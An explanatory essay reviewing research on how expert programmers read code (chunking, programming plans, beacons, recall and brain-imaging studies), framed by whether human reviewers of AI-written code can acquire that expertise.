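# How expert programmers read code, and whether reviewers of AI-written code can gain that expertise

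## The study of how programmers read code, and the question AI raises

Program comprehension means working out what a piece of code does, how and why, well enough for the task at hand. Reading code is a large part of a programmer's job. Feitelson, in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, cites a survey in which 95% of developers called understanding code an important part of their work. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied program comprehension since the 1970s, but according to Siegmund, in *Program Comprehension*, progress stopped in the mid-1990s for more than a decade. Much of the theory therefore dates from a time when programs were smaller and programmers had fewer tools. The subject is topical again because language models now write much of the code that people read.

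### What it means to understand a program

Here are four lines in the programming language Python:

```
total = 0
for price in prices:
    if price > 100:
        total = total + price
```

The computer starts a total at zero, goes through a list of prices, and adds each price above 100 to the total. Someone who can explain this knows what the code does and how, but not why. The 100 might be a customs threshold or the point at which a shop offers free delivery, and a reader can't tell from the four lines. A programmer who has to change the threshold needs to find out what it is for, but one who only wants to be sure that the loop doesn't change the price list already understands the code well enough for that purpose.

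Programmers reading code build a mental model, an internal picture of the program's parts, their behaviour and their purposes. *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution*, by von Mayrhauser and Vans, describes a model that spans many levels, from knowing that a program is an operating system to knowing that one variable increases inside one loop. In this account, programmers build the model from two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, which they carry from job to job, covers programming languages, standard methods and the usual solutions to common problems. Software-specific knowledge concerns one program and grows as they read it.

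A veteran who opens an unfamiliar program knows a lot about programming in general but almost nothing about that program. A beginner who has maintained a single billing system for three years may know that system well but little else about programming. Arguments about AI and programming skill often fail to distinguish these two kinds of knowledge. "I don't understand this code because I didn't write it" is a complaint about one program, while "I'm losing the ability to read code" is about a general skill.

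Professional programmers do much of their reading in code review, where someone other than the author examines a proposed change before the team accepts it. The reviewer can approve the change, ask for corrections or reject it.

The author of the code may now be a machine, either a chat assistant or a coding agent. A chat assistant answers a request with some text, and the programmer copies the useful lines into the program by hand. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says 80% of its production code is Claude-written* dates this way of working at the AI company Anthropic to the years from 2023 to 2025. Coding agents, which came next, edit the program's files directly, run the program, read the error messages and try again, with little step-by-step direction. Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026), in *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, had a Google model work alone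 for 11 hours on about 205,000 lines of code in nearly 800 files, to find out what was making the software slow. Google shipped two of the resulting optimisations, and its engineers rejected four others in review. A programmer using a chat assistant at least handles each snippet before review, but after an overnight run like this one, the reviewer may be the first person to read the code.

### How researchers measure comprehension

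Researchers can't observe a mental model, so they give programmers a task that should require one and infer understanding from their performance. Feitelson points out that the choice of task in effect determines what "comprehension" means in that experiment.

Recall was a popular early measure of understanding. Participants study a program and then write it down from memory, on the theory that people remember what they have understood. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman found that programmers recalled a program better when its lines were in working order than when he had scrambled them, and that more experienced programmers recalled the working version better. But the measure suits only short programs, of perhaps 20 or 30 lines, and programmers rarely memorise code at work. It can also penalise people who understood the code. Someone who remembers the last line above as `total += price`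 has written an equivalent instruction, but it would count as an error because it doesn't match the original.

Predicting output is easier to mark. The researcher supplies the prices 50, 120 and 200 and asks for the final total, which is 320. But a patient reader can reach 320 without understanding what the loop is for, by tracing the code, which means working through its instructions one at a time as the computer would. Feitelson therefore counts this task as a test of local meaning. If the researcher takes the code away before asking about the output, the reader must have understood the code as a whole.

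Two studies of indentation, the practice of setting lines further to the right to show which belong together, show how much the task matters. A 1983 experiment used a 102-line program, asked questions about its structure, and found that indentation had some effect. Many years later, other researchers repeated the work with 17-line functions, asked participants to predict the output, and found that indentation made no important difference. Feitelson suspects that the second task gave readers no reason to use the layout.

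Open questions, such as what a program is for or what it should be called, come closest to the definition of comprehension, but they need human judges and a marking scheme. For a program that listed the words in a text with their frequencies, one team gave a third of the points each for seeing that it counted words, that it printed each distinct word, and that it printed the count alongside. Multiple-choice questions are easier to mark, but they let people guess. One study offered *full pathname* and *full mathname* as options, and only the first makes sense as a name. Asking people whether they have understood is easier still, but a reader's sense of having understood is different from the ability to answer questions afterwards.

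The task most relevant to code review is finding planted errors. The researcher makes a small change to working code, known as a mutation, and sees whether the reader notices. Here too the result depends on the error. A reader can spot a misspelt command by scanning, with no idea of what the program does. Changing `>` to `<` in the example produces a total of the cheap items, and noticing that requires knowing which items the total should include. Changing `>` to `>=` affects only an item priced at exactly 100, and the four lines alone don't show whether that is a mistake. To notice an omission, the reader needs an expectation of what the code should contain. Whatever the error, the task is artificial because participants who are told to find a bug know that there is one.

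Most of these tasks yield a time and a number of errors, and an experiment by Shulamyt Ajami and colleagues suggests that the two should not be merged into one score. Readers took slightly longer on loops that counted down than on ordinary loops, but they made more mistakes on loops with an unusual starting or stopping point. Feitelson relays the researchers' interpretation that time reflects difficulty and errors reflect surprise, which would mean that a reviewer who is quick and wrong has a different problem from one who is slow.

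Other methods follow reading as it happens. In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking while they work. Teresa Shaft and Iris Vessey used this method and found that programmers put forward hypotheses about a program when they knew its subject area, and drew inferences from the code when they did not. The recordings take a lot of work to transcribe and analyse, which Siegmund thinks has deterred many researchers. Participants can also report only what they can put into words, so the transcript may miss recognition that takes half a second.

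Eye trackers can capture fast events, recording where a reader looks and in what order. One eye-tracking study showed that when code repeats a structure, readers give the first instances most of their attention and later ones progressively less. But eye movements do not show how the reader understood the code. Brain imaging has shown that working out what code means engages regions linked to working memory, attention and language, in a different pattern from finding syntax errors. This is still far from establishing whether a particular person has understood a particular program. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the neuroscientific methods as expensive, limited in scope and hard to generalise from.

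### Short programs, stripped of names

The main criticism of the classic experiments concerns the materials participants were given. *A Retrospective on How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Information About Code*, by Ko, Myers and colleagues, gives the example of a 1982 study by the computer scientist Mark Weiser. Weiser tested whether programmers hunting for a bug mentally pick out a "slice" of the program, meaning the lines that can affect a particular value. His participants debugged programs of 75 to 150 lines on paper. He had removed the comments (notes for human readers) and replaced variable names with arbitrary symbols. Afterwards the participants recognised relevant slices far more often than irrelevant ones, and two decades of work on computing slices automatically followed.

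The same treatment turns the earlier example into this:

```
a = 0
for b in c:
    if b > 100:
        a = a + b
```

The computer does exactly what it did before, but a human reader can no longer tell that the code is about prices. Ko and colleagues object that programmers may think in slices when they have nothing else to go on, but that this leaves open what they do when they have names, comments and search tools. In their own experiment, which they date to 2004, they recorded every on-screen action as developers used a full set of modern tools to repair and extend a painting program of about 500 lines. The developers followed connections between parts of the code, as Weiser would have predicted, but they collected something looser than a slice, a working set of places that might matter.

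Weiser tested what people remembered at the end, whereas the later study tracked what they did along the way, so it does not refute his result. A 500-line program is also still tiny. But the later study does show that a result from bare printouts can be true and still describe only part of what programmers do at their desks.

Removing names doesn't always make code harder to read. Eran Avidan and Feitelson took six real functions and gave some readers the original names, which were presumably meant to help, and others the letters a, b, c and so on. For three of the functions, the readers' times did not differ significantly, and only people reading the original names made mistakes.

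Researchers keep their programs small and bare so that they can control their experiments. Siegmund and colleagues counted 39 factors that can influence the result of a comprehension experiment, from the programming language to the participants' motivation. If each factor had only two settings and every combination needed five people, the experiment would require 2³⁹ × 5 participants, or about 2.7 trillion. Researchers therefore have to simplify, and they have usually done so by giving up realism. The alternative is to watch professionals at their real work, as von Mayrhauser and Vans did with a system of more than 40,000 lines, but such studies have few participants and little control over conditions.

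The criticism applies to some findings more than others. A ten-line snippet is a fair way to study how someone reads a loop, but researchers can learn very little from it about how people find their way around a large system. Understanding a large system takes weeks, and the hard part is often knowing where to look.

### How much code AI writes

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, stated in its filing for a stock-market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. LeMagIT used the figure in the title of its article, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, tries to distinguish writing code from deciding what to write by estimating how much of the research and development AI carries out itself.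 People were still in charge of most of that work; Claude "leads" 26% of it, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

Google's position looks similar. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that AI is automating some components of AI research and development, "but humans remain involved". It also finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of that work.

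Machines now do most of the typing, but people still do much of the judging, partly by reading code, and they are having trouble keeping up. By June 2026 human code review had become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Ko and colleagues had expected this kind of pressure for a slightly different reason. They thought language models would keep making enough mistakes that someone would have to understand their output. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the amount of code is now also a burden.

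### The question in two parts

Nearly all of today's experienced reviewers learned to program by writing code, usually for years before they were asked to review other people's. It is therefore difficult to tell how much of their skill at reading code comes from having written it. Someone who starts now and directs coding agents from the first week will have a very different background.

That raises the questions of whether expertise in reading code comes from writing it, and whether people who mostly read code can acquire it. Even if today's experts gained their expertise by writing code, there may be another way to gain it. Research on comprehension has no ready answer to either question. Lehmen and colleagues observe that, after decades of work, it is still unclear what part experience, expertise and knowledge play in understanding programs well.

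People tend to give one of three answers. Some think that programmers must write code to learn to read it expertly, because writing code, getting it wrong and fixing it teaches things that reading doesn't. Others think reading practice is enough if it is designed well, so that learners have to predict, explain and hunt for errors instead of skimming. A third group expects automated tests and machine review to replace human reading, which would make it much less important whether the next generation can acquire the skill.

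## Chunking: how experts group lines of code into larger units

Whether people can become expert code readers without writing much code depends on what experts have that beginners lack. One of the earliest answers was that experts have a large stock of chunks, which are groups of code elements that a reader perceives and remembers as single units. Lehmen and colleagues still describe chunking as a critical process in program comprehension.

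### How chunking works

People can keep only a few things at once in working memory, the short-term store for what they are thinking about. The psychologist George Miller put the limit at about seven items, and a later estimate is three to five. Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021), in *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, measured how many variables' values people can remember. They showed 15 people with basic Python skills ten pairs such as `x = 4`, for two seconds each, and then asked for the values. With no other task to do, people remembered about seven on average, though individuals varied widely. The researchers also found that people whose working memory is under load give one variable's value to another.

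This Python loop exchanges the first ten elements of two lists, `a` and `b`:

```
for i in range(10):
    temp = a[i]
    a[i] = b[i]
    b[i] = temp
```

The expression `a[i]` means the element at position `i` in list `a`. The variable `temp` holds a copy of that element because the next line overwrites `a[i]`.

Someone in their first week of programming may have to take in every symbol separately. The loop contains 29 items (14 words and names, 14 punctuation marks and one number), far more than working memory can hold. With a little practice, `a[i]` becomes one item, and later so does a whole instruction. The reader still has to work out what the three indented instructions do together. If `a[i]` is 3 and `b[i]` is 8, the reader has to mentally copy 3 into `temp`, change `a[i]` to 8, change `b[i]` to 3, and then notice that the two values have changed places.

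An expert has seen this arrangement many times, recognises it from memory, and replaces the three lines with a label, "swap". The first line is an ordinary counting loop, so the expert has only three items to remember: the loop, its limit of ten, and a swap between `a` and `b`. The expert can then combine these into one larger unit, "exchange the first ten elements", and in a longer program can group that unit with others until a whole page becomes "shuffle the cards" or "sort the orders". *Learnable Programming* (2017) similarly counts 17 items for a beginner and two for an expert in the opening line of a JavaScript loop.

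Such counts are idealised, because nobody can directly observe the units a reader has in mind. They illustrate the theory's claim that experts have no more room in working memory than anyone else, but fit more code into each slot.

### Chess positions and scrambled programs

The theory came to programming from chess. The psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. A master remembered the pieces in larger groups than weaker players did, according to *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*. When researchers rearranged the pieces at random, the masters lost their large advantage. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* reports Simon and Chase's explanation that random positions contain few familiar groups for a master to recognise.

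McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues (1981), in *Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers*, ran the equivalent test with code. They tested 24 beginners starting their first course in the language ALGOL W, 23 intermediates who had just finished one, and six experts who taught the language and had more than 2,000 hours of programming experience. Half the people at each skill level saw a working 31-line ALGOL W program, and half saw the same lines scrambled. In each of five trials, they had two minutes to study the program and three minutes to write down as much of it as they could.

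Experts recalled clearly more of the working program than beginners did, but not significantly more of the scrambled version. If experts simply had better memories, they should have remembered more of both.

The working program included a swap much like the one above. By the last trial, two of the three experts could reproduce its middle line, compared with one of the 12 intermediates and none of the 12 beginners. But only one expert reproduced the line before it, and only one the line after. This seems odd if experts remember a swap as a single unit. The scoring may explain it, because a line counted only if it was reproduced word for word. It may also be chance, since the six experts were split between two versions, leaving three in each group. The overall pattern is better supported than these details, because Shneiderman's earlier recall experiment, which tested 79 people, had similar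 results.

These results only partly match those from chess. In chess, most of the skill gap appears on the first look and then shrinks, whereas the gap in McKeithen's study grew over the five trials. The researchers suggest that a chess position is a picture in which a master recognises groups at a glance, while the programmers had to read the program several times to work out what its parts did. If so, chunking code takes some effort as well as recognition.

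Scrambling probably reduces the experts' advantage without removing it altogether. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, pooled studies from several domains and found that experts keep a reliable advantage even with random material. They attribute this to a few small chunks that survive by chance. McKeithen's results with a scrambled program hint at this, because only the experts tended to recall some familiar pieces of loops near the top. McKeithen's study had three experts, so it could easily have missed a small overall advantage.

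### What experts put in a chunk

Recall scores show that experts group code but not how they group it. In a second experiment, McKeithen and colleagues gave 22 people a set of 21 cards, each with one of ALGOL W's reserved words on it. Reserved words, such as IF, WHILE or TRUE, have a fixed meaning in the language. After learning the words, each person recited all of them 25 times, usually starting from a word the researchers had chosen. People tend to finish one group before they start the next, so the researchers treated words as a chunk if a person recited them together every time.

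Seven of the eight experts kept IF, THEN and ELSE together, the words that make a program choose between two actions. So did three of the six intermediates and one of the eight beginners. Beginners tended to group words by first letter or length, or to string them into stories, and one recited TRUE, IS, REAL, THEN, FALSE. The intermediates mixed the experts' and beginners' approaches.

Unlike the beginners, the experts grouped the words by what they do in code, so their groups were much alike from one expert to the next. The experts' groups were not significantly more organised or more deeply nested than the beginners'. Learning the words in alphabetical order, for example, organises them thoroughly but doesn't help someone read a program.

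*Knowledge Structures of Computer Programmers* (Adelson, 1981) found a similar difference with lines of code. Five novices and five experts saw 16 lines one at a time, in random order, and then recalled as many as they could. They did this nine times. The lines came from three short programs, though nobody told the participants. Novices grouped the lines by grammatical type, recalling assignments with assignments and loops with loops. Experts grouped them by program and recalled each program's lines in the order a computer would run them.

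Ten people is a small sample, but another study using a different method gave a compatible result. Détienne's *Expert Programming Knowledge* describes a study in which Rist asked experts and novices to divide programs into groups of lines that "did the same thing". Experts grouped lines almost entirely by programming plans, which are stereotyped pieces of code for common goals, while novices used a mix of plans and syntax. People relied less on plans when the programs were complex.

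Shneiderman and Mayer (1979), in *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior*, had already proposed a model that accounts for this. Syntactic knowledge covers the rules of a particular language, such as whether to write `=` or `:=` to assign a value to a variable. It is arbitrary, so people learn it by rote and easily forget it. Semantic knowledge covers ideas that are largely independent of any one language. It has levels, rising from what an assignment does, to how to exchange two values, to methods of sorting, and finally to knowledge of a field such as airline reservations.

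In this model, a reader uses syntactic knowledge to turn the written code into "internal semantics", a layered representation of what the code does. The reader recognises the function of a few statements, then joins these chunks into larger ones until they cover the whole program. After that, the exact wording matters little, and the reader can explain the program or rewrite it in another language. Swapping two values has the same function in Python and ALGOL W, so this kind of chunk belongs to the general knowledge that programmers carry from job to job. That would also explain why a second programming language is usually easier to learn than the first.

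One of Shneiderman's experiments fits the model. FORTRAN had two forms of the IF instruction, one with more complicated syntax. In the experiment, 24 first-term students did better with the simpler form, while 24 advanced programmers did equally well with both. Shneiderman and Mayer thought that the advanced group could easily translate either form into the same meaning.

The layout of the code may also help or hinder chunking. In another experiment, 30 students took a comprehension test on one of three versions of the same program. Those whose version was divided into parts with a clear purpose averaged 89.5 out of 100, those with an undivided version 77.3, and those with arbitrary divisions 67.9. But the differences were not statistically significant, and when 39 students took a similar test in another language, those with the undivided version scored highest. If the effect is real, reviewers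 who split a large change in the wrong places could find it harder to understand than if they had left it whole.

### What abstraction costs

A reader who has replaced three lines with the label "swap" may miss a mistake in one of them. Suppose the last line of the loop were `b[i] = a[i]`. With 3 and 8 as the starting values, the computer would change `a[i]` to 8 and then copy that 8 back into `b[i]`, losing the 3 from both lists. A beginner who traces every line will end up with two 8s, but an expert who sees `temp` and thinks "swap" may not look closely at the last line.

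Adelson tested this difference in focus with eight programs. Participants first studied a flow chart that described either what the program did or how it worked. They then saw the program and answered a question about one or the other. When the chart and the question did not match, experts were faster on the "what" questions but novices were faster on the "how" questions, and the errors followed the same pattern. In a 1984 article, *When novices surpass experts*, Adelson again concluded that, by default, experts mentally represent what a program does, while novices represent how it works.

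Experts sometimes do as well as novices on detail. In *Mental Representations Constructed by Experts and Novices in Object-Oriented Program Comprehension*, participants studied a database program for 35 minutes. Experts and novices did equally well on questions about the program text, but experts did better on questions about the situation that the program represented.

In *Not Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Lister, Simon and colleagues give an example close to what a reviewer faces. The code appears to count the numbers that two sorted lists have in common. The lists share three numbers, but the loop stops one position early, so the answer is 2. The researchers asked eight computer science teachers to think aloud as they solved it. Five of them worked out what the code was for, and two of those five missed the early stop. Of several hundred students, who mostly traced the code by hand,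 65% answered correctly and 21% chose 3. Five teachers are too few to compare success rates, but the two who went wrong had correctly recognised the code's purpose and gave the answer it should have produced.

Détienne saw the same thing in debugging. Experts had trouble detecting an error when they strongly expected a particular value, because they did not check whether it was there. She thought this was even more likely when the reader had written the program.

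A label can also be wrong from the start. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (Feitelson, 2015) describes a study of recursion, in which a procedure calls itself. More than half of the 30 novices seem to have mistaken it for a loop. Only three really understood it, compared with eight of the nine more experienced people. For most of these novices, labeling the code as something familiar hid their failure to understand it.

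Experts can return to the detail when they have a reason to. They answered questions about how a program worked as quickly as novices did when Adelson's flow chart matched the question. Détienne and the computer scientist Elliot Soloway found that experts working on programs that computed an average traced the loop with actual values, apparently because they knew from experience that counters in such loops cause trouble. Part of a reviewer's skill is probably knowing which chunks to check line by line.

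### What recall leaves open

Recall depends partly on knowing what programs usually contain, so a good recall score is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. Anyone who knows that BEGIN goes with END can write down an END without having noticed it, and McKeithen and colleagues accept that their experts may have guessed some lines in this way. The same knowledge can also lead readers to misremember code. Détienne's participants remembered a counter called J as I, and one recalled a separate subprogram for creating stock records that the program did not contain.

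A better memory for code does not guarantee quicker understanding either. McKeithen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which more skilled or experienced programmers took less time to write programs and get them running, but were no faster at debugging, modifying or comprehending a new program. However, *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022), a review of the field, reports that most studies find novices worse at grasping the abstract meaning of code, although results vary.

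Shneiderman and Mayer acknowledged that researchers still had to show that recall measures comprehension, but they had some evidence that it does. They gave 60 students a 26-line program to modify and later recall. Half the students got a version with a short summary at the top, and the other half got one with many small comments on individual lines. The students with the summary did better at both tasks.

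Recall experiments reveal even less about where chunks come from. McKeithen and colleagues call their result "simply a correlation" between expertise and a way of organising knowledge. To show that acquiring this organisation produces the skill, they write, researchers would have to follow the same people as they learn. Useful chunks do seem to begin forming early, since the intermediate programmers in their study already shared some groupings with the experts after a single course. But a programming course normally involves both reading and writing code, and the experts had programmed for years and also taught, so the results don't show which of these activities formed the chunks.

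Chase and Simon thought that chess players acquire chunks through study as well as practice. The chunks seem to be specific to the positions players know. When players face positions from openings outside their repertoire, their recall and problem-solving drop so far that a grandmaster performs like a master. If code works the same way, someone who has seen a great deal of one kind of program will have fewer useful chunks for another, however they gained that experience. Shneiderman and Mayer likewise attributed semantic knowledge to both programming experience and instruction, but did not test how much each contributes. None of these researchers compared people who had mostly written code with people who had mostly read it.

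## Plans and beacons: how experts recognise code from the top down

In top-down comprehension, the reader forms a hypothesis about what the code does and looks for evidence for it, whereas Shneiderman and Mayer's reader starts with individual statements and joins them into larger and larger units. Experienced programmers often have a good idea of what they will find before they read any code. Someone who opens a program called `print_invoices`, for example, expects it to look up customers, add up amounts and lay out a page, and can look for those parts.

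### Brooks's theory

In 1983 Ruven Brooks published an influential theory of top-down comprehension, which Tiemens sets out step by step in *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension* (1989). Brooks thought that programmers write a program by translating a problem in the world into code, usually through several other fields of knowledge. In an example from von Mayrhauser and Vans, writing a program to manage stock requires knowledge of the goods, accounting (should the cost of an item include its storage?), mathematics and a programming language. To understand the program, a reader has to reconstruct these translations. Brooks thought readers do this by guessing first and then checking their guesses.

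Suppose a reviewer comes across this Python function:

```
def warmest(temperatures):
    best = 0
    for t in temperatures:
        if t > best:
            best = t
    return best
```

The name alone is enough for the reader to form a primary hypothesis, a general guess about what the whole program does. Here, the guess is that the function finds the highest temperature in a list. This leads to more specific, subsidiary hypotheses. The function probably goes through the list one item at a time, remembers the highest temperature so far, and replaces it when it finds a higher one. The reader refines one of these guesses until it is specific enough to check against the code, then returns to the others. Which guess comes first depends on the reader's purpose. Someone fixing the layout of a printed report may never form a hypothesis about how the program calculates the figures.

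To check a guess, the reader scans the code for beacons, which are features that typically indicate a particular operation. In `warmest`, the beacon is a comparison inside a loop, followed by a replacement. A typical beacon for sorting is a pair of loops containing code that compares two values and swaps them. A name can also be a beacon, such as `Sort` for a procedure. While looking for one beacon, readers notice strong beacons for other things, and these influence their later guesses. For example, a reader who happens to see a sort will tend to assume later that the program involves sorting.

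Once the reader finds the evidence, the matching lines count as explained. In Brooks's theory, the reader fully understands the program when every hypothesis matches some code and every piece of code has one explanation.

Brooks identified three ways in which a hypothesis can fail:

- The reader can't find any code to support it. A reviewer who expects `warmest` to ignore faulty readings will look for a check and not find one.
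- The same code fits more than one hypothesis. Code that swaps two values could be part of a sort, but it could also be part of an undo command.
- Some of the code remains unexplained. If `warmest` also added 273 to every temperature, a reader who expected it only to find the highest would have to work out why.

The reader can then adopt a new hypothesis or reconsider which lines do what. Tiemens thinks people usually reconsider the lines, because they can rarely think of many other hypotheses. If a program prints numbers in ascending order, readers are unlikely to give up the idea that it sorts them just because they can't find the sort. However, von Mayrhauser and Vans report that experts drop questionable hypotheses much more quickly than novices do.

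### Programming plans and rules of discourse

The reader Brooks describes needs to know what to expect. In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Soloway and Ehrlich proposed that experts get their expectations from two kinds of knowledge. They know programming plans, which are the stereotyped pieces of code that Rist's experts used to group lines, and rules of discourse, which are the conventions for putting plans together.

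*Knowledge restructuring and the development of expertise in computer programming* (Davies, 1992) compares plans to the "scripts" that psychologists use to explain how people understand familiar events, such as a meal in a restaurant. If a friend says she ordered the fish and then paid, the listener assumes she ate it.

A plan works like a form with blanks. In Détienne's example, the plan for a counter, the purpose is to count how often something happens, the starting value is 0, the update is to add 1, and the usual setting is a loop. A reader who recognises one of these entries can supply the rest from memory. Détienne showed experienced programmers Pascal programs one instruction at a time and asked what they expected in the rest of the program. When they saw a whole-number variable called `I`, they inferred that it was a counter and that there would be a loop. When they saw `I:=1`, they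 expected `I:=I+1` to follow.

In these cases a detail in the code reminded the reader of the plan, and the reader then used the plan to work out what else to expect. Top-down reading therefore involves some bottom-up reading, at least until the reader recognises something.

Rules of discourse are like the conventions of conversation. Programmers expect a variable's name to reflect what it is for. The list given by von Mayrhauser and Vans includes several more:

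- A program updates a variable in the same way as it first sets it.
- It contains no code that has no use.
- If it tests for a condition, the condition can be true.
- A piece of code does not do two jobs in a way that isn't obvious.
- `if` introduces something that happens at most once, and `while` something that may need repeating.

A computer will run a program that breaks all of these rules. The rules matter only to human readers, who draw conclusions from them.

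### What happens when code breaks the rules

Soloway and Ehrlich tested their theory with pairs of short programs. One program in each pair followed the rules of discourse and the other broke at least one. Both versions ran, and in most pairs they produced the same results. In one pair, the programs capped prison sentences at 99. The conventional version used `if`, and the other used `while`, which works equally well but suggests a repetition that never happens.

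Another pair of programs read ten letters and kept one in a variable called `LeastLetter`. In one version, the variable starts at "z" and the program replaces its value with any letter that comes earlier in the alphabet, so it ends up holding the earliest. In the other, it starts at "a" and the program replaces its value with any later letter, so it ends up holding the latest, despite its name. Davies reprints both programs, but his caption says that the correctly named one breaks the rule. This may only be a slip, but such code can easily confuse people.

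In their first experiment, Soloway and Ehrlich removed a line from each program and asked novice and advanced programmers to fill in the line that best completed it. They did not say what the program was for. One of the programs printed the square roots of ten numbers. In Python, it would look roughly like this:

```
for i in range(10):
    ____________
    if num < 0:
        num = -num
    print(num, sqrt(num))
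```

The missing line reads a number typed in by the user. The unconventional version had an extra line before the loop that set `num` to 0. This didn't affect the program's results, because the missing line immediately replaced the 0. But if a program updates a variable the same way it first sets it, the extra line should lead the reader to expect another assignment, not an instruction to read a number.

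Overall, the advanced programmers filled in 61% of the lines correctly and the novices 48%. The advanced group did significantly better on the conventional programs, but on the unconventional ones it dropped to the novices' level. According to Détienne, the advanced programmers tended to give the answer that would have suited the conventional version, which is the kind of mistake the theory predicts.

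Only experts took part in the second experiment. They saw each program three times and tried to reproduce it word for word, adding to or correcting their answer after each viewing. The experiment focused on recall of the few "critical" lines that made a program conventional or unconventional. People tend to recall the most typical members of a category first, so if experts store a program as a set of plans, they should recall the critical lines early when those lines are typical of a plan. The experts recalled more of the critical lines from the conventional programs, and recalled them earlier.

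These experiments are a more demanding test of expert knowledge than the earlier ones with scrambled code. McKeithen's scrambled program made no sense, so expertise was unsurprisingly of little use. Soloway and Ehrlich's unconventional programs worked, and a patient reader could have traced them. Experts lost their advantage because the code was unusual, even though it was not much more complicated.

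Standard measures of complexity can miss this kind of difficulty. Davies describes a study in which Soloway, Ehrlich and the psychologist John Black analysed three versions of a program, two of which broke rules of discourse. Neither a measure based on the number of operations and the items they acted on, nor one based on the program's logical structure and levels of nesting, distinguished the conventional version from the other two. The researchers could show where the rules had been broken, but they had no way to turn this into a score.

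### Which lines experts notice

If experts look for beacons, they should pay more attention to some lines than to others. Susan Wiedenbeck tested this in 1986 by asking programmers to study a sorting program briefly and then recall it. Tiemens reports the results:

| | Beacon lines recalled | Other lines recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 77% | 47% |
| Novices | 13% | 30% |

The experts recalled beacon lines better than other lines, and better than the novices did. Both differences were statistically significant. The novices appeared to recall the other lines better than the beacon lines, but that difference was not significant. It may have arisen because they seemed to recall the program from the top of the page down, and many of the beacon lines were deep inside it. Some of the other lines were also very easy to remember because they contained only "begin" or "end".

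Experts sometimes remembered only the general meaning of a beacon. For example, they knew they had seen a sort, but not which kind. As in other recall experiments, they may also have guessed some lines.

Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002) used increasingly refined methods to study how programmers with different levels of experience understand a typical simple program. They found that novices "discriminate very little between areas of the program" and use different features as beacons than experienced programmers do.

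This suggests that beacons depend on the reader as well as on the code. A swap inside a loop stands out to people who already associate it with sorting. So telling beginners to skim code as experts do would probably not help them much, because they don't yet know what to look for.

### What brain imaging adds

Top-down reading should take less mental effort than reading statement by statement. Siegmund, Peitek and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Measuring Neural Efficiency of Program Comprehension* using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which shows where the brain is using more oxygen. They scanned eight students and three professional programmers.

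Before the scan, the participants studied a set of short functions, such as one that computed an average. In the scanner, they saw altered versions and decided whether each did the same thing as a function they had studied. For comparison, they also worked out the output of functions whose variable names did not reveal their purpose. Both tasks activated largely the same brain areas, but activity was lower when participants were recognising functions they had studied. The researchers concluded that comprehension based on familiar cues is more efficient.

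Their summary goes further and describes the results as "confirming that beacons ease comprehension", but a direct test of beacons did not support this. The researchers prepared four versions of each studied function, with meaningful or scrambled names and a neat or disrupted layout, and found no significant differences in brain activity between them. In a later summary of the same work, *Neural Efficiency of Top-Down Program Comprehension*, Peitek, Siegmund and colleagues (2018) write that they "failed to find a significant effect from beacons".

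The lower activity may therefore have had little to do with beacons. The participants had just studied the functions, and recognising a function may be easier than calculating its output. Siegmund and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have required more recognition than comprehension. They found no difference in activation between this task and searching for errors such as a missing semicolon.

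The test of beacons also had weaknesses. In the published example, the version "without beacons" replaces the names of the function and its counter with nonsense but keeps `sum` and `average`. It also keeps the loop that adds up the numbers, which a programmer might recognise without any names. With only 11 participants, the study could have missed a small effect.

The researchers had expected brain areas associated with memory to become active when people retrieved programming plans, but they did not see this. They suggest possible reasons: their participants may have been too inexperienced to have formed plans, the brain may store plans in the same circuits it uses for comprehension, or the theory may be wrong.

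Other studies have found signs of expertise in the brain without testing plans directly. Kuo and Prat (2024), in *Computer programmers show distinct, expertise-dependent brain responses to violations*, recorded electrical activity in the brains of 62 Python programmers as they read lines of code. Lines with an implausible meaning produced a distinct response after 300 to 500 milliseconds, and lines with invalid syntax after 500 to 800 milliseconds, so readers evidently register some violations of their expectations within a second. However, the sensitivity that increased with expertise was to invalid syntax, while the theory of plans is mainly about meaning. Ikutani, Kubo and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Programmers Have Fine-Tuned Cortical Representations of Source Code*, identified seven brain regions in which the representation of code is closely related to programming expertise. This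 doesn't establish what the expertise consists of, and the best evidence for plans still comes from behavioural experiments.

### When recognition goes wrong

The function `warmest` has a bug. Given the temperatures 12, 19 and 15, it correctly returns 19. But given −8, −3 and −11, it returns 0, which isn't in the list, because `best` starts at 0 and none of the temperatures is higher. The programmer could fix this by starting with the first temperature in the list, using `best = temperatures[0]`.

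A reader who follows Brooks's procedure can easily miss the mistake. The name correctly describes what the function is supposed to do, and the expected beacon is there. None of the three kinds of failure occurs. The reader expects a starting value and finds one, and no line is left unexplained.

Détienne separates recognising a plan from evaluating it, which includes checking that the details meet the plan's requirements. In a plan for finding the highest value in a list, the starting value must not be higher than every item. Starting at zero is safe for prices or rainfall but gives the wrong answer if every number is negative, so whether it is a mistake depends on what the numbers represent. A reader tracing the code would find the bug only if they thought to try such a list. An expert who has made this mistake before may check the starting value straight away, much as the experts in Détienne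 and Soloway's study checked counters.

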